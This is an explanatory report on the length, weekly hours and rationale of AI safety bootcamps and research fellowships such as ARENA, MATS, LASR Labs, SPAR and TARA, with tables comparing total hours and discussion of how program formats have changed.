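# Program length and intensity in AI safety bootcamps and research fellowships

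## The programs and how long they last

AI safety training programs are short courses and research placements for people who want to work on the risks of advanced AI. AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their developers did not intend. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study what happens inside them, and design safeguards meant to hold even if a model behaves badly. Other researchers study laws, company policy and international agreements.

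The project list of SPAR, a part-time program that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, gives a rough idea of how the work divides by topic. Its spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects. About 58 dealt with alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend), evaluations and control, and about 45 with policy and governance. Another 21 were on security and 18 on mechanistic interpretability (working out how a neural network arrives at its outputs). Biosecurity, philosophy and the welfare of AI systems had a handful each. These counts add up to 166, so some projects were probably counted under two topics.

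Organisers mostly cite a shortage of trained researchers to explain why people enter this work through programs of a few weeks or months. MATS, a nonprofit that runs research fellowships in Berkeley and London, calls the field talent-constrained and looks for people whom the usual routes might overlook, such as technical researchers with no background in machine learning. Cambridge ERA:AI, which runs a fellowship in Cambridge, England, argues that the next two to three years could be critical for reducing the risks from AI. If true, that is a reason to prefer a program of months to a doctorate. AI Safety Camp, an online program, says that more and more people early in their careers want to test whether the work suits them. All three organisations had an interest in making these claims, since two were recruiting applicants and the third was raising money.

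### What participants do

A bootcamp is a full-time taught course of two to five weeks. Participants work through set exercises, mostly in code, and usually finish with a capstone, a short project of their own. The best-documented example is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which scheduled its ninth run in London for 5 October to 6 November 2026, with about 30 places. The first week is an optional review of neural networks. The second covers interpretability and transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The third covers reinforcement learning, in which participants train systems by reward. In the fourth, on evaluations, they build some simple AI agents and a test for language models. The fifth week is for the capstone.

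ARENA's participants program in pairs on most days, with teaching assistants available to help, and the material becomes more open-ended as the course goes on. They have about eight hours of reading and exercises to complete before they arrive. Almost everyone attends all five weeks, including the optional one. ARENA counted only two participants who skipped the optional week in the May–June 2026 run.

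Other bootcamps teach the same curriculum in less time. CAMBRIA covers a version of it in three weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to a participant's account, *CAMBRIA's 1st edition*. Grantable, a directory of grants, lists it as an active program of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. ARBOx, in Oxford, takes two weeks. OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026) set the fourth edition for 28 June to 10 July 2026, with lectures in the morning and pair programming in the afternoon. Participants build a small language model from scratch and replicate one or two papers.

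Some short courses are not based on ARENA. Iliad offered a three-week introduction to technical alignment in Berkeley in August and selected applicants for their mathematical ability (*Announcing*, 2026). ML4Good (2026) calls its eight-day residential courses "bootcamps", though they are shorter than the usual range, and runs a governance and strategy track as well as a technical one.

Each participant in a research fellowship, called a fellow, carries out a research project under a mentor rather than working through set exercises. The mentor is typically a researcher at an AI company, a nonprofit, a government institute or a university. Fellows spend little of the week with their mentor. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* tells fellows to expect at least one hour together in a 40-hour week, plus messages in between. A research manager, whose job is to keep the project moving, also meets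 most fellows weekly. Fellows traditionally hand in a research plan midway and present their results at a symposium at the end. They also have workshops and seminars, but organise most of their time themselves.

Fellowships differ in how participants choose projects. In the MATS stream led by staff of the AI company Anthropic, mentors pitch projects at the start, and fellows have about a week to try them out before stating their preferences. At LASR Labs, in London, participants spend the first week comparing possible projects. Teams of three or four then have twelve weeks to write and submit a paper. At Pivotal, also in London, each fellow works with an external mentor for nine weeks. The typical output is a paper or policy brief (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026, *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*).

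Programs outside technical work also commonly last about three months. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, for research on AI governance, runs from 18 January to 9 April. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which runs CAMBRIA, also offers a nine-week fellowship, advertised in *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)*. The University of Chicago lists the longer Anthropic Fellows Program as four months of full-time research on an empirical project, with the goal of producing a public output such as a paper.

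Some fellows work past their program's stated length. MATS funds selected fellows to continue their research for another six to twelve months, and Pivotal does so for up to six months. The extension can last longer than the fellowship itself.

Part-time programs suit people who want to keep a job or continue their studies, and they can offer either research or bootcamp-style training. SPAR mentees work remotely on a three-month research project. AI Safety Camp also runs online for about three months, with teams working on projects chosen in advance. TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, is closer to a bootcamp. Its participants meet on 14 Saturdays in their own cities in the Asia-Pacific region, work through selected parts of the ARENA curriculum in pairs, and finish with a capstone project. A teaching assistant guides them online.

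Comparing "bootcamps" with "part-time programs" therefore mixes up the kind of work people do with their schedule. ARENA and TARA cover much of the same content on different schedules, while TARA and SPAR have similar schedules but involve quite different work.

### Length, intensity and total hours

Calling one program "longer" than another can mean several things. Length is the number of weeks from start to finish. Intensity is the number of hours of program work in each week. Multiplying the two gives total hours:

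total hours = weeks × hours per week

A five-week bootcamp at 40 hours a week takes 200 hours, and a twelve-week fellowship at the same intensity takes 480. A 13-week part-time program at 5 to 20 hours a week takes 65 to 260 hours.

Organisers publish a program's length in weeks much more often than its weekly hours, so the table below needs some assumptions. MATS states 40 hours a week for its twelve-week program. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* gives 5 to 20 hours a week, and the Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)* gives 10 for AI Safety Camp. ARENA's figure is based on an older timetable in McDougall and O'Rourke's *AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)* (2023), which described weekdays from nine to five with no compulsory weekends. A participant in the previous run reported spending 40 or more hours a week. The table assumes 40 hours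 a week for the remaining full-time programs and eight hours per Saturday for TARA, and marks each of these assumptions with an asterisk.

| Program | Latest or next dates | Length | Hours per week | Total hours | Relocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARBOx | 28 June–10 July 2026 | 2 weeks | 40* | 80 | Yes, Oxford |
| CAMBRIA | Listed as active | 3 weeks | 40* | 120 | Yes, Cambridge, Massachusetts |
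| ARENA | 5 October–6 November 2026 | 5 weeks (first optional) | 40 | 200 (160 without the first week) | Yes, London |
| Pivotal | 29 June–28 August 2026 | 9 weeks | 40* | 360 | Yes, London |
| ERA | 18 January–26 March 2027 | 10 weeks | 40* | 400 | Yes, Cambridge, England |
| MATS, autumn | 28 September–4 December 2026 | 10 weeks | 40* | 400 | Usually, Berkeley or London |
| MATS, winter | 19 January–10 April 2027 | 12 weeks | 40 (20 by exception) | 480 (240) | Usually, Berkeley or London |
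| MATS, summer | 1 June–20 August 2027 | 12 weeks | 40 | 480 | Usually, Berkeley or London |
| LASR Labs | 11 January–9 April 2027 | 13 weeks | 40* | 520 | Yes, London |
| Anthropic Fellows | Several cohorts a year | 4 months (about 17 weeks) | 40* | About 680 | Shared workspace in Berkeley or London |
| SPAR | 16 February–16 May 2026 | 3 months (about 13 weeks) | 5–20 | 65–260 | No, remote |
| AI Safety Camp | January–April 2026 | 3 months (about 13 weeks) | 10 | About 130 | No, online |
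| TARA | 7 March–13 June 2026 | 14 weeks | 8* | 112 | No, for residents of a host city |

"Yes" in the last column applies to people who do not already live nearby. MATS considers remote participation case by case and can cut the commitment to 20 hours a week for exceptionally strong candidates with other responsibilities. Someone who needs a J-1 visa cannot take this half-time option in the United States but could take it remotely or from Britain.

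ARENA and MATS have the same intensity but very different lengths. LASR Labs and SPAR have about the same length, but a LASR participant works two to eight times as many hours. A part-time program can total more or fewer hours than a bootcamp. At 5 hours a week, SPAR totals fewer hours than the two weeks of ARBOx, while at 20 it exceeds the five weeks of ARENA. SPAR matches ARENA's total at a little over 15 hours a week (200 hours ÷ 13 weeks). AI Safety Camp, at 10 hours a week, totals slightly more than the three full-time weeks of CAMBRIA.

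These totals are nominal, and probably least exact for bootcamps. Lunch breaks bring a nine-to-five schedule below 40 hours a week, while evening talks and an office that stays open at night add hours. In a two-week residential course, an extra two hours a day would add a quarter to the total. The part-time figures record the hours participants commit to, and a busy month at work can easily reduce the hours they actually put in.

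Total hours also combine different kinds of time. About 40 of LASR's 520 hours go to choosing a project. An hour of set exercises with a teaching assistant nearby is hard to compare with an hour working alone on a failed experiment. Extensions can also be much longer than the main phase. Six further months of full-time research at MATS would add roughly 1,040 hours (26 weeks × 40 hours), more than double the hours in the twelve-week program.

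Program lengths also change over time. ARENA ran for six weeks in its second iteration and four in its third, and now runs for four or five. MATS held its first autumn fellowship in 2026, as part of what it calls a shift to three fellowships a year. That fellowship lasted ten weeks and the next two will last twelve, possibly because MATS has to fit more fellowships into the year.

### Four questions behind the choice

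Someone with 200 hours could spend them over five weeks in London, or over three months at home at about 15 hours a week. The organisers of the different formats have in effect bet differently on which is better, and the answer depends on four questions.

The spacing of sessions may affect how fast people learn skills and how long they retain them. Bootcamps use massed practice, with the hours close together and a teaching assistant in the room. TARA uses spaced practice, with Saturday sessions a week apart. Participants may forget some of the material between sessions, or they may use the week to absorb it.

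The time allowed for a research project varies widely between programs. ARENA allows one week for a capstone, LASR Labs twelve weeks for a team's paper, and MATS up to a further year for fellows who win an extension. These lengths can all be reasonable if the projects differ in kind, since replicating a known result is less work than producing a new one.

A 40-hour program week leaves participants little time to catch up if they fall behind or get ill. Part-time programs can also make for a heavy week when combined with a job. A person who works 40 hours a week and spends another 20 on SPAR is working 60 hours, which is more than the nominal week of a full-time fellow.

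Participants may give up pay, progress in a job or degree, or time with family. How much they give up depends on the stipend and the distance from home as well as on the hours. TARA specifically recruits people who cannot relocate or commit full-time. Without its format of 14 Saturdays, they might not be able to attend any program.

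## The case for bootcamps of two to five weeks

Bootcamp participants attend full-time, but only for a few weeks. ARENA has published reports on most of its runs, so its case for this format is the easiest to examine. Its report on its eighth run, in May and June 2026, lists four aims: to find strong participants, teach them the machine learning skills needed for AI safety work, introduce them to the field's community, and help them move into AI safety jobs sooner. Only the second aim is about teaching. ARENA puts its exercises online, so a good programmer can work through them at home, but will not meet many researchers that way.

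### Five weeks at ARENA

In ARENA's optional first week, participants learn PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, and study backpropagation, the method for calculating how to adjust a network's internal settings to reduce its errors. ARENA lets people skip this week only if they already know the material and could not attend the program otherwise.

In the second week, participants build GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and practise interpretability on it. In one exercise, they reproduce a published study of how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", tracing which parts of the model pick out "Mary". After the core exercises, they choose from a long list of others.

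In the third week, participants write reinforcement learning agents for simple simulated environments, then apply similar methods to language models. In the fourth, they write a multiple-choice test for current models and run it with Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK AI Security Institute. They can also go on to study AI control, which is about how to use a model safely even if it may be working against its users.

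For the fifth-week capstone, ARENA encourages participants to replicate a paper and perhaps extend it, though it will support other well-scoped projects. That week also includes careers talks and one-to-one conversations with former participants. ARENA added both in 2025, after participants in the previous run found the end of the course abrupt.

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by a former participant and teaching assistant who is now a research manager at MATS, describes a day that runs from ten to six, slightly later than the nine to five in ARENA's early calls for applicants. With a lecture at ten, lunch at noon and a break at half past three, this leaves 5.5 to 6.5 hours of work a day. Over five weeks, that comes to about 140 to 160 hours, well below the 200 hours of five nominal 40-hour weeks.

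After the lecture, pairs who get stuck on the day's exercises can call a teaching assistant through a "summon TA" function in Slack. At the end of the day, everyone fills in a two-minute form, and ARENA feeds the answers into an algorithm meant to match people with the partners they work best with. After the optional week, guest researchers give at least two talks a week.

### Teaching to a timetable

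Bootcamps can keep to a timetable because they teach established skills. A teacher who has watched earlier groups build GPT-2 can estimate fairly well how long the next group will need. Research is harder to schedule because a researcher cannot know on Monday whether an experiment will have worked by Friday.

ARENA took much of this approach from MLAB, a machine learning bootcamp that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research ran in Berkeley in 2022. MLAB participants would write many small programs instead of reading papers or trying to replicate whole ones. In Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*, Buck Shlegeris explained that he believed people learn much faster this way because they find out sooner whether they have got something right. In one MLAB exercise, participants wrote every layer of an image-recognition network themselves and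 then loaded a trained model's settings into it. If they had made a mistake, the network would not work properly. ARENA's exercises come with unit tests, which are short programs that check an answer.

ARENA's week on evaluations fits Shlegeris's argument. Participants in the eighth run said its exercises gave them less immediate feedback than those in earlier weeks, and they thought its material would have been the easiest to learn alone, though that may only be because the subject is easier.

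Bootcamps can also keep to their timetable partly because participants don't have to finish all the material. ARENA's exercise sets often deliberately contain more than a day's work, and the former teaching assistant says ARENA advises participants to skip some exercises or look at the solutions when time is short. Redwood Research told applicants that not everyone would complete the curriculum, and that it cared more about deep understanding.

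A second argument is that many people could learn this material alone but never would. One participant in ARENA's eighth run valued the program less for the speed of learning than for "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". ARENA regards this as a key part of what it offers. JamesH, who helps run the program, accepts that this does not apply to everyone. When asked about someone who seemed able to learn interpretability alone, JamesH said that a person who mainly wanted to improve at interpretability could probably find better uses for the time.

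These accounts come from people who chose to attend a bootcamp, and people who study well alone have less reason to apply. The accounts are also clearer evidence for structure than for full-time hours, since TARA, a part-time program, also gives participants a partner, a teaching assistant and a fixed time each week.

Being in London full-time probably also gives participants company and fewer distractions. ARENA runs at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office that houses research organisations and several fellowships, and participants repeatedly said they learned most about the wider field over lunches and dinners there. ARENA expected participants in a full-time online version, planned for early 2024, to complete fewer exercises than those in the office. If that expectation was right, working in the office helps participants in addition to working full-time.

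### Finding the weeks

Short courses can fit into gaps that a three-month fellowship cannot. Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (2021) scheduled the first MLAB for 3 to 22 January 2022 and allowed people to leave early if their term or job started before it ended. A two-week course like ARBOx can fit between New Year and the start of term at Oxford.

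ARENA is harder to fit around a degree or a job. Its October–November 2026 run fell in the middle of the university term, and five weeks would use up most or all of many employees' annual leave. Nine of the 34 people selected for ARENA's seventh run could not attend, for various personal reasons. ARENA now gives about six weeks' notice because participants in the fourth run found a month too short for planning.

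Someone who misses one run can wait for the next. ARENA scheduled three runs in 2026, starting in January, May and October, and three people selected for its sixth run deferred to the seventh. Frequent runs also help organisers keep the course up to date. ARENA reports that techniques in the field can become obsolete within months, and it added material on AI control and several other subjects for the eighth run. It can also test smaller changes. It swapped the order of the reinforcement learning and evaluations weeks between the fourth and fifth runs, and saw no substantial difference in how participants engaged with either.

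ARENA runs three times a year but trains only about 85 people, in groups of just under 30, though 571 people applied for the May run alone. MATS, a longer program, trains more than 200 people a year, according to *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*. Short courses can in principle serve more people with the same number of desks, but only if organisers can find the staff, housing and money to keep the desks full.

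### Trying out the work

A bootcamp also lets people who are unsure about AI safety research try it before they commit to a fellowship, a doctorate or a change of job. ARENA covers travel, housing and meals but pays no stipend, so participants mainly give up their time and any pay they would have earned.

In ARENA's eighth run, participants' average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10. ARENA concludes that the course works well as a test of fit. The rises in the fifth, sixth and seventh runs were smaller, at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4 points.

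A rise in average confidence is weak evidence that participants are testing their fit for the field, because a useful test would show some of them that they are a poor fit. ARENA asked the question on the last day, when people who had enjoyed five weeks in London might well have felt confident about the field whether or not it suited them. The final figures also exclude one participant who left partway through and who may have discovered a poor fit. ARENA acknowledges that the course could lower some people's confidence and says this would be equally useful.

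Changes in participants' career goals are more convincing evidence. Eighteen of the 26 participants in the eighth run said their goals had shifted at least partly during the program, and four called the change significant. In *ARENA 2.0*, their report on the 2023 run, O'Rourke and McDougall say they were surprised that several participants had become more interested in governance, because the program was meant to train technical researchers. Someone who learns in six weeks that they prefer policy work avoids spending much longer training for technical research.

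A bootcamp only lets people try the kind of work it contains. They may enjoy a month of exercises with a partner and then dislike a year of experiments that mostly fail. The capstone gives them only a short taste of this. And if the only purpose were to find out whether the work suits them, ML4Good's eight-day courses would do that more cheaply than ARENA's five weeks.

### How ARENA settled on five weeks

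MLAB lasted three weeks, with an optional fourth for final projects. Shlegeris designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy, so commercial programming bootcamps probably influenced the format. MLAB was more intense than ARENA is now. Redwood Research told applicants for the second run to expect about eight hours of pair programming a day, five or six days a week, plus lectures and reading. It held that run in August 2022 and had no plans for a third, but other groups adopted the curriculum. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* advertised a two-week course based on it.

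ARENA's first run had only five full-time participants. O'Rourke and McDougall give its size but not its length. The second ran for six weeks, from 22 May to 30 June 2023, and aimed to give participants at least 240 hours to think about alignment, which is exactly six weeks of 40 hours. In the call for applicants, McDougall explained that running for longer than MLAB would let participants go deeper and leave more time for supervised projects. ARENA planned 30 working days:

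| Topic | Days planned |
|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 5 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6 |
| Training at scale | 4 |
| Capstone projects | 6 |

The third run, in January 2024, took four weeks. ARENA dropped the separate chapter on training at scale (spreading the training of a large model over many processors), which had received some of the lowest ratings, and replaced the capstones with paper replications. Cost may also have played a part. O'Rourke and McDougall had found the second run expensive and thought they could keep most of its value on a much tighter budget, although their example of a saving was office space. ARENA returned to five weeks for the fourth run, later in 2024, by adding a week on evaluations, and has kept that length since.

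Bootcamp length has therefore depended mostly on which topics are covered. ARENA added a week when it added a subject, and the reports do not mention any trial that taught the same material at two different speeds.

After ARENA's sixth run, in autumn 2025, eight of the 27 participants said the program was too short, and one said it was too long. The main requests were for two weeks on interpretability and more time for capstones. ARENA planned to keep five weeks "for now" and gave no reason. Cost is one plausible explanation, since a sixth week would have meant housing and feeding nearly 30 people for longer. ARENA also had reason to be cautious about the survey, which covered only people who had found time to attend and so could not show how many others a sixth week would have kept away.

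### Exercises and research

The main objection to bootcamps is that exercises with known answers do not teach people to do research. Researchers have to decide which experiment to run, set up the computing for it, and judge whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by a former teaching assistant, argues that new researchers lack these skills, and that ARENA's small, self-contained exercises remove the uncertainty that would develop them. The proposal would keep the program's length but replace its content. Applicants would show that they already knew the main ARENA material. After an optional week on research engineering, they would spend four weeks on short projects, most lasting a week, perhaps with MATS fellows as mentors.

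The proposal also suggests that ARENA benefits the field mainly as a signal, because selection is evidence to other programs that someone is capable, whether or not the course taught them much. At least four people went from ARBOx to competitive fellowships after only two weeks of similar teaching. The former teaching assistant suspects they would have had a very good chance anyway, and recommends ARBOx over ARENA because it offers much of the value in 40% of the time. Four people are too few to settle the question, and their success is equally consistent with two weeks of good teaching helping a lot.

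ARENA's organisers see the bootcamp as preparation for research programs. O'Rourke and McDougall hoped participants would go on to MATS or ERA to develop as independent researchers, and several from the 2023 run did join ERA. ARENA's latest call mentions former participants at MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal. On this view, a bootcamp doesn't need to teach research skills if its participants get into a later program that does.

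Replying to the proposal, JamesH agreed that four weeks of projects would probably teach more to people who had already mastered the ARENA material. But few people master it alone, so such a course might not attract enough applicants. JamesH also pointed out that many programs already offer research while relatively few teach the underlying skills. Another commenter expected participants to be rusty and to need carefully prepared projects of 20 to 30 hours, which would restore much of the structure the proposal would remove.

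The objection has probably grown stronger as AI systems have taken over more of the coding. One of the most frequent requests from participants in the eighth run was for more material on working with coding agents. Writing a network by hand may still help participants notice when an agent has made a mistake, but ARENA has not tested this.

ARENA has also compared the outcomes of applicants who narrowly got in with those of applicants who narrowly missed out. This is a fairer comparison than most program surveys, because people near the cut-off should be similar in ability. JamesH reports that attending affected whether they went on to do good work, but ARENA has not published the analysis, and JamesH concedes that the effect could come from having ARENA on an application.

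## The case for ten to thirteen weeks of full-time research

Research fellows spend about three months on a question nobody has answered yet. Organisers hope this will teach them judgement about research, or "research taste". In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues describe taste as knowing which questions to investigate, which assumptions to test, how to measure progress and when to drop a line of work. They asked fellows to rate their own taste from 1 to 10, where 1 meant they needed a lot of guidance, 5 meant they could tell when they were stuck but could not necessarily find a better direction, and 10 meant they could lead a research team.

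The argument for a program lasting months is that researchers get slow feedback on their choice of question. A bootcamp participant who writes a faulty network finds out within minutes, but a researcher who picks a poor question may not find out for weeks, because they first have to build an experiment, run it and interpret the result. Someone with a one-week capstone chooses once and leaves before learning much about whether the choice was good. In twelve weeks, a fellow can choose badly, notice, and choose again, with a mentor who may have seen similar ideas fail. One mentor in the winter 2023–24 program thought that becoming a good researcher depended partly on the hours spent doing research, including hours on failed projects.

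LASR Labs makes a related argument about choosing projects in its call for the winter 2027 program. It says that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter, and that hiring managers at AI safety organisations rank taste among the skills they most want. It also says that learning to tell which projects are promising often takes many years. If so, three months can only be a start, and the case for a fellowship is that three months is a much better start than five weeks.

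### The two calendars

In LASR's first week, "week 0", participants study a handful of proposed projects and how each might reduce risks from AI, then say which they prefer. They practise judging other people's ideas more than coming up with their own. Each team then works with a supervisor, typically from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation group Apollo Research or a university. LASR also runs workshops on writing and engineering, and each team posts its paper as a preprint or submits it to a workshop or conference.

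Four people working on a LASR paper for 40 hours a week over twelve weeks put in 1,920 hours, compared with 480 for a MATS fellow working alone. LASR's record of finishing papers is therefore weak evidence about what one person can finish in twelve weeks.

MATS has a looser calendar. Most fellows settle their project with their mentor in the early weeks, but how much practice they get at choosing a question varies considerably by "stream", a group of fellows who work under the same mentor or mentors. In MATS's *Autumn 2026* listing, the mentors of a stream on scheming (AI systems that secretly work against their developers' intentions) set the overall direction. A biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude, meets them for half an hour every Monday and Thursday, and will not debug code. In the stream at the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley, most fellows work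 on several projects, and a typical fellow spends about a quarter of the time collaborating or learning about other people's research.

Fellows in the winter 2023–24 MATS program had to submit a research plan halfway through. The plan had to name the risk their research addressed, explain how the work would reduce it, and list activities and outputs. Former fellows graded the plans, and the median score was 76 out of 100. In its retrospective on the summer 2023 program, MATS reported that some fellows neglected the plan and that some mentors told fellows to get on with their research instead.

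MATS (2026) held the closing symposium of its winter program on 28 March. All 87 fellows contributed to the poster session, which had 54 posters, so many fellows must have shared one. Several teams also gave talks based on their mid-program plans. One team had entered an autonomous AI agent in more than 30 hacking competitions, and another had surveyed Americans about their worries about AI. Posters can present unfinished work, so full participation does not show that twelve weeks were enough to finish the projects.

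The median MATS fellow in winter 2023–24 reported two hours of contact with their mentor a week, which would come to 24 hours over a twelve-week program. In the same survey, 38% of fellows called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS, and half of the others named their peers. One fellow credited their mentor's advice on research directions and said they would have done "waaaaay less valuable research" alone. Another, who worked remotely, had only one meeting of 20 to 30 minutes a week by the end and did most of the project without the mentor's help.

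### A twelve-week time budget

The table below illustrates how a fellow might spend twelve weeks, and what could happen if the program were two weeks shorter. The time for choosing a question roughly matches LASR's week 0 and the early weeks at MATS. The other figures are assumptions.

| Activity | Twelve-week program | Ten-week program |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 0.5 weeks (20 hours) | 0.5 weeks (20 hours) |
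| Choosing the question | 1.5 weeks (60 hours) | 1.5 weeks (60 hours) |
| Setting up code, data and computing | 1.5 weeks (60 hours) | 1.5 weeks (60 hours) |
| Writing the research plan | 0.5 weeks (20 hours) | 0.5 weeks (20 hours) |
| Experiments that lead nowhere | 3 weeks (120 hours) | 2 weeks (80 hours) |
| Experiments that reach the final paper or poster | 3 weeks (120 hours) | 2 weeks (80 hours) |
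| Writing up and presenting | 2 weeks (80 hours) | 2 weeks (80 hours) |
| **Total** | **12 weeks (480 hours)** | **10 weeks (400 hours)** |

On these assumptions, only three weeks of a twelve-week fellowship, or 120 hours, go to experiments that end up in the result. Meetings and talks take up some of that time. MATS's *Summer 2022* page describes two or three seminars or workshops a week. Together with an hour-long meeting with the mentor and a half-hour meeting with the research manager, these would take about four hours a week, leaving 108 of the 120 hours. Fellows can skip some of the talks, and many have. MATS held 23 seminars in summer 2023, decided that this was too many given the attendance, and held 12 the following winter.

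If a twelve-week program has six weeks for experiments, cutting two weeks shortens the program by a sixth but the experiments by a third, because everything else takes as long as before. The fellow also has less room for mistakes. If it takes two weeks to recognise a dead end, two dead ends would use up all four remaining weeks of experiments, whereas the longer program would leave two weeks to try something else.

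This result assumes that the other tasks cannot shrink. Fellows who know they have ten weeks may pick a smaller question or choose one faster. The Technical Governance Team, a policy group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), planned an eight-week fellowship for 2026 with one week for choosing a project and seven for doing it. Fellows can also finish their papers after the program, as those in the Anthropic stream at MATS often do with further funding.

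AI coding agents may also be weakening the case for the extra two weeks. LASR now offers guidance on automating research, and its winter 2027 call added automated research skills to the reasons for choosing the program. If agents cut the set-up time in the table from a week and a half to half a week, a ten-week fellow would have five weeks for experiments, almost as many as a twelve-week fellow had without agents. Agents would probably save less time on choosing the question and interpreting the results, which are the parts meant to build judgement.

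Some fellows get extra weeks before the main program. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, runs a MATS stream that starts with a preliminary phase. According to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), about 32 candidates would spend five weeks online, from 2 February to 6 March 2026, and only some would continue to the full program. In the winter 2023–24 version, 30 people spent three weeks on lectures, papers and pair programming, then two weeks on a research sprint. Ten went on to the main phase. The successful pairs continued their sprint projects, so they started the main phase with a question chosen and some work done.

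Nanda made those decisions mainly on how people did in the two-week sprint, so an experienced mentor can apparently see a good deal of someone's research ability in that time. This suggests that a program meant mainly to identify good researchers could be much shorter than three months. Three months could still be needed to develop judgement, which may take much longer to acquire than to show.

### Why programs cluster around three months

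The budget explains why organisers might want more than eight weeks, but not why so many stop at twelve or thirteen, since a fourth month would add more time for experiments. Several practical reasons might explain the limit, and some fit the calendars better than others.

University summers are the most obvious explanation for the three-month length, and may be where it came from, but they cannot be why winter programs keep it. Students are free for about three months in summer, and universities run research placements during that time. The University of Otago in New Zealand, for example, offers a ten-week full-time studentship over the southern summer. MATS's June-to-August program fits a northern summer well. But MATS and LASR Labs also run programs from January to April, in the middle of term, and LASR Labs ran its summer 2026 program from 20 July to 16 October, which would overlap with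 the start of many students' academic year. Students still made up 48% of MATS fellows in winter 2023–24, compared with about a third the summer before.

Limits on visa stays seem a less important reason for programs of this length. About half of MATS fellows are international, but MATS lets fellows who win an extension stay in Berkeley, which would be hard to offer if many had to leave after three months. LASR helps participants who need a British visa through the Government Authorised Exchange scheme, and does not cite any limit on their stay as a reason for its thirteen weeks.

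Conference deadlines matter to fellows who want to publish, but they do not seem to determine program length. LASR counts a preprint as a finished paper, and a team can post one at any time. After its spring 2024 extension, MATS considered "soft project milestones aligning with conference deadlines" for later extensions, which are the months after the main phase when many papers get finished.

Mentors' availability is a stronger reason for keeping programs short. Rocket and colleagues asked mentors what they would give up by taking one more fellow, and 95% said it would slow their own projects. A senior researcher may be more willing to commit to three busy months than to six. Mentors continue to work with some fellows during extensions, but usually meet them less often. This suggests a limit on how long mentors will give a fellow close attention, but it doesn't explain why the limit would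 be twelve weeks instead of ten or sixteen.

A three-month program also lets organisers run two or three groups a year with the same staff and office, as LASR (twice) and MATS (three times) did in 2026. A six-month program could not run three times a year unless the groups overlapped.

Programs may also copy one another, or change length for reasons unrelated to research time. PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers from fields that study intelligence in nature, extended its residency to three months in 2024, when it moved to the London Initiative for Safe AI. It reported more publication-ready work than the year before, but the longer residency may not be the reason. PIBBSS had also hired a program director and admitted more senior fellows, and it credits the fellows' seniority for the more complete work.

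### MATS from eight weeks to twelve

MATS has changed the length of its main phase several times, so its history might show what the extra weeks are for.

| MATS program | Main phase | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 10 July–1 September | 8 weeks, after a training phase in June |
| Winter 2023–24 | 8 January–15 March | 10 weeks |
| Winter 2026 | 5 January–27 March | 12 weeks |
| Summer 2026 | June–August | 12 weeks |
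| Autumn 2026 | 28 September–4 December | 10 weeks |
| Winter 2027 | 19 January–10 April | 12 weeks |

The first increase was smaller than it looks. Before the eight-week research phase in 2023, fellows had a four-week training phase with a course on AI alignment, though about a quarter attended none of its discussion groups. For the next program, MATS dropped the training phase for everyone outside Nanda's stream and held weekly discussions of AI strategy during the first seven weeks of research. Most fellows therefore had a longer research phase but a shorter program overall. The discussions also took time from research. One fellow estimated that each took about half a day, including the reading, and found that time harder to spare as deadlines approached. The median fellow attended four of the seven discussions.

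MATS does not explain the extra two weeks in its reports on either program. Program length was not among the eight lessons and planned changes it listed after summer 2023. Rocket and colleagues give one possible motive for going beyond ten weeks. Many fewer mentors than expected found that the winter program had advanced their own research agenda. They attribute this mainly to first-time mentors expecting more than could be done in ten weeks. But MATS did not give this or any other reason for the length when it advertised a twelve-week program for winter 2026.

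MATS gave no reason for the ten-week autumn program either. It said it runs three fellowships a year to expand capacity, which explains the extra program but not why it was two weeks shorter. A twelve-week program with the same start date would have ended on 18 December, a month before the winter fellows were due to arrive. That was possible, but staff would have had less time to prepare, and extensions, which usually begin about two weeks after the main phase, would have started around New Year. The crowded calendar is a plausible explanation, but MATS has not confirmed it. MATS announced a return to twelve weeks for the winter 2027 program, again without giving a reason.

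### What fellows say they gain

In January 2026, MATS reported that fellows gave its latest completed program an average rating of 9.4 out of 10, with a median of 10. But fellows can enjoy three months in Berkeley without becoming better researchers, so these ratings are weak evidence that the program improves their judgement.

A MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025 asked former fellows how the program had helped them. Of the 123 respondents, 32 named greater research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor, according to an unsigned analysis of the survey. The analysis concludes that connections and credentials matter more than skill, but this is true only if the last three answers are counted together, since skill was the most common single answer. The survey was optional, and the analysis notes that successful and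 engaged alumni were more likely to reply.

The most detailed figures on learning are now history, because they come from the shorter programs of 2023 and early 2024. Fellows in the ten-week winter program rated themselves before and after on 10-point scales:

| Self-rated ability, winter 2023–24 | Average change |
|---|---|
| Breadth (knowing the research agendas of major organisations) | +1.93 |
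| Depth (technical skill in their own area) | +1.53 |
| Research taste | +1.35 |
| Theory of change (explaining how research would reduce risk) | +1.25 |

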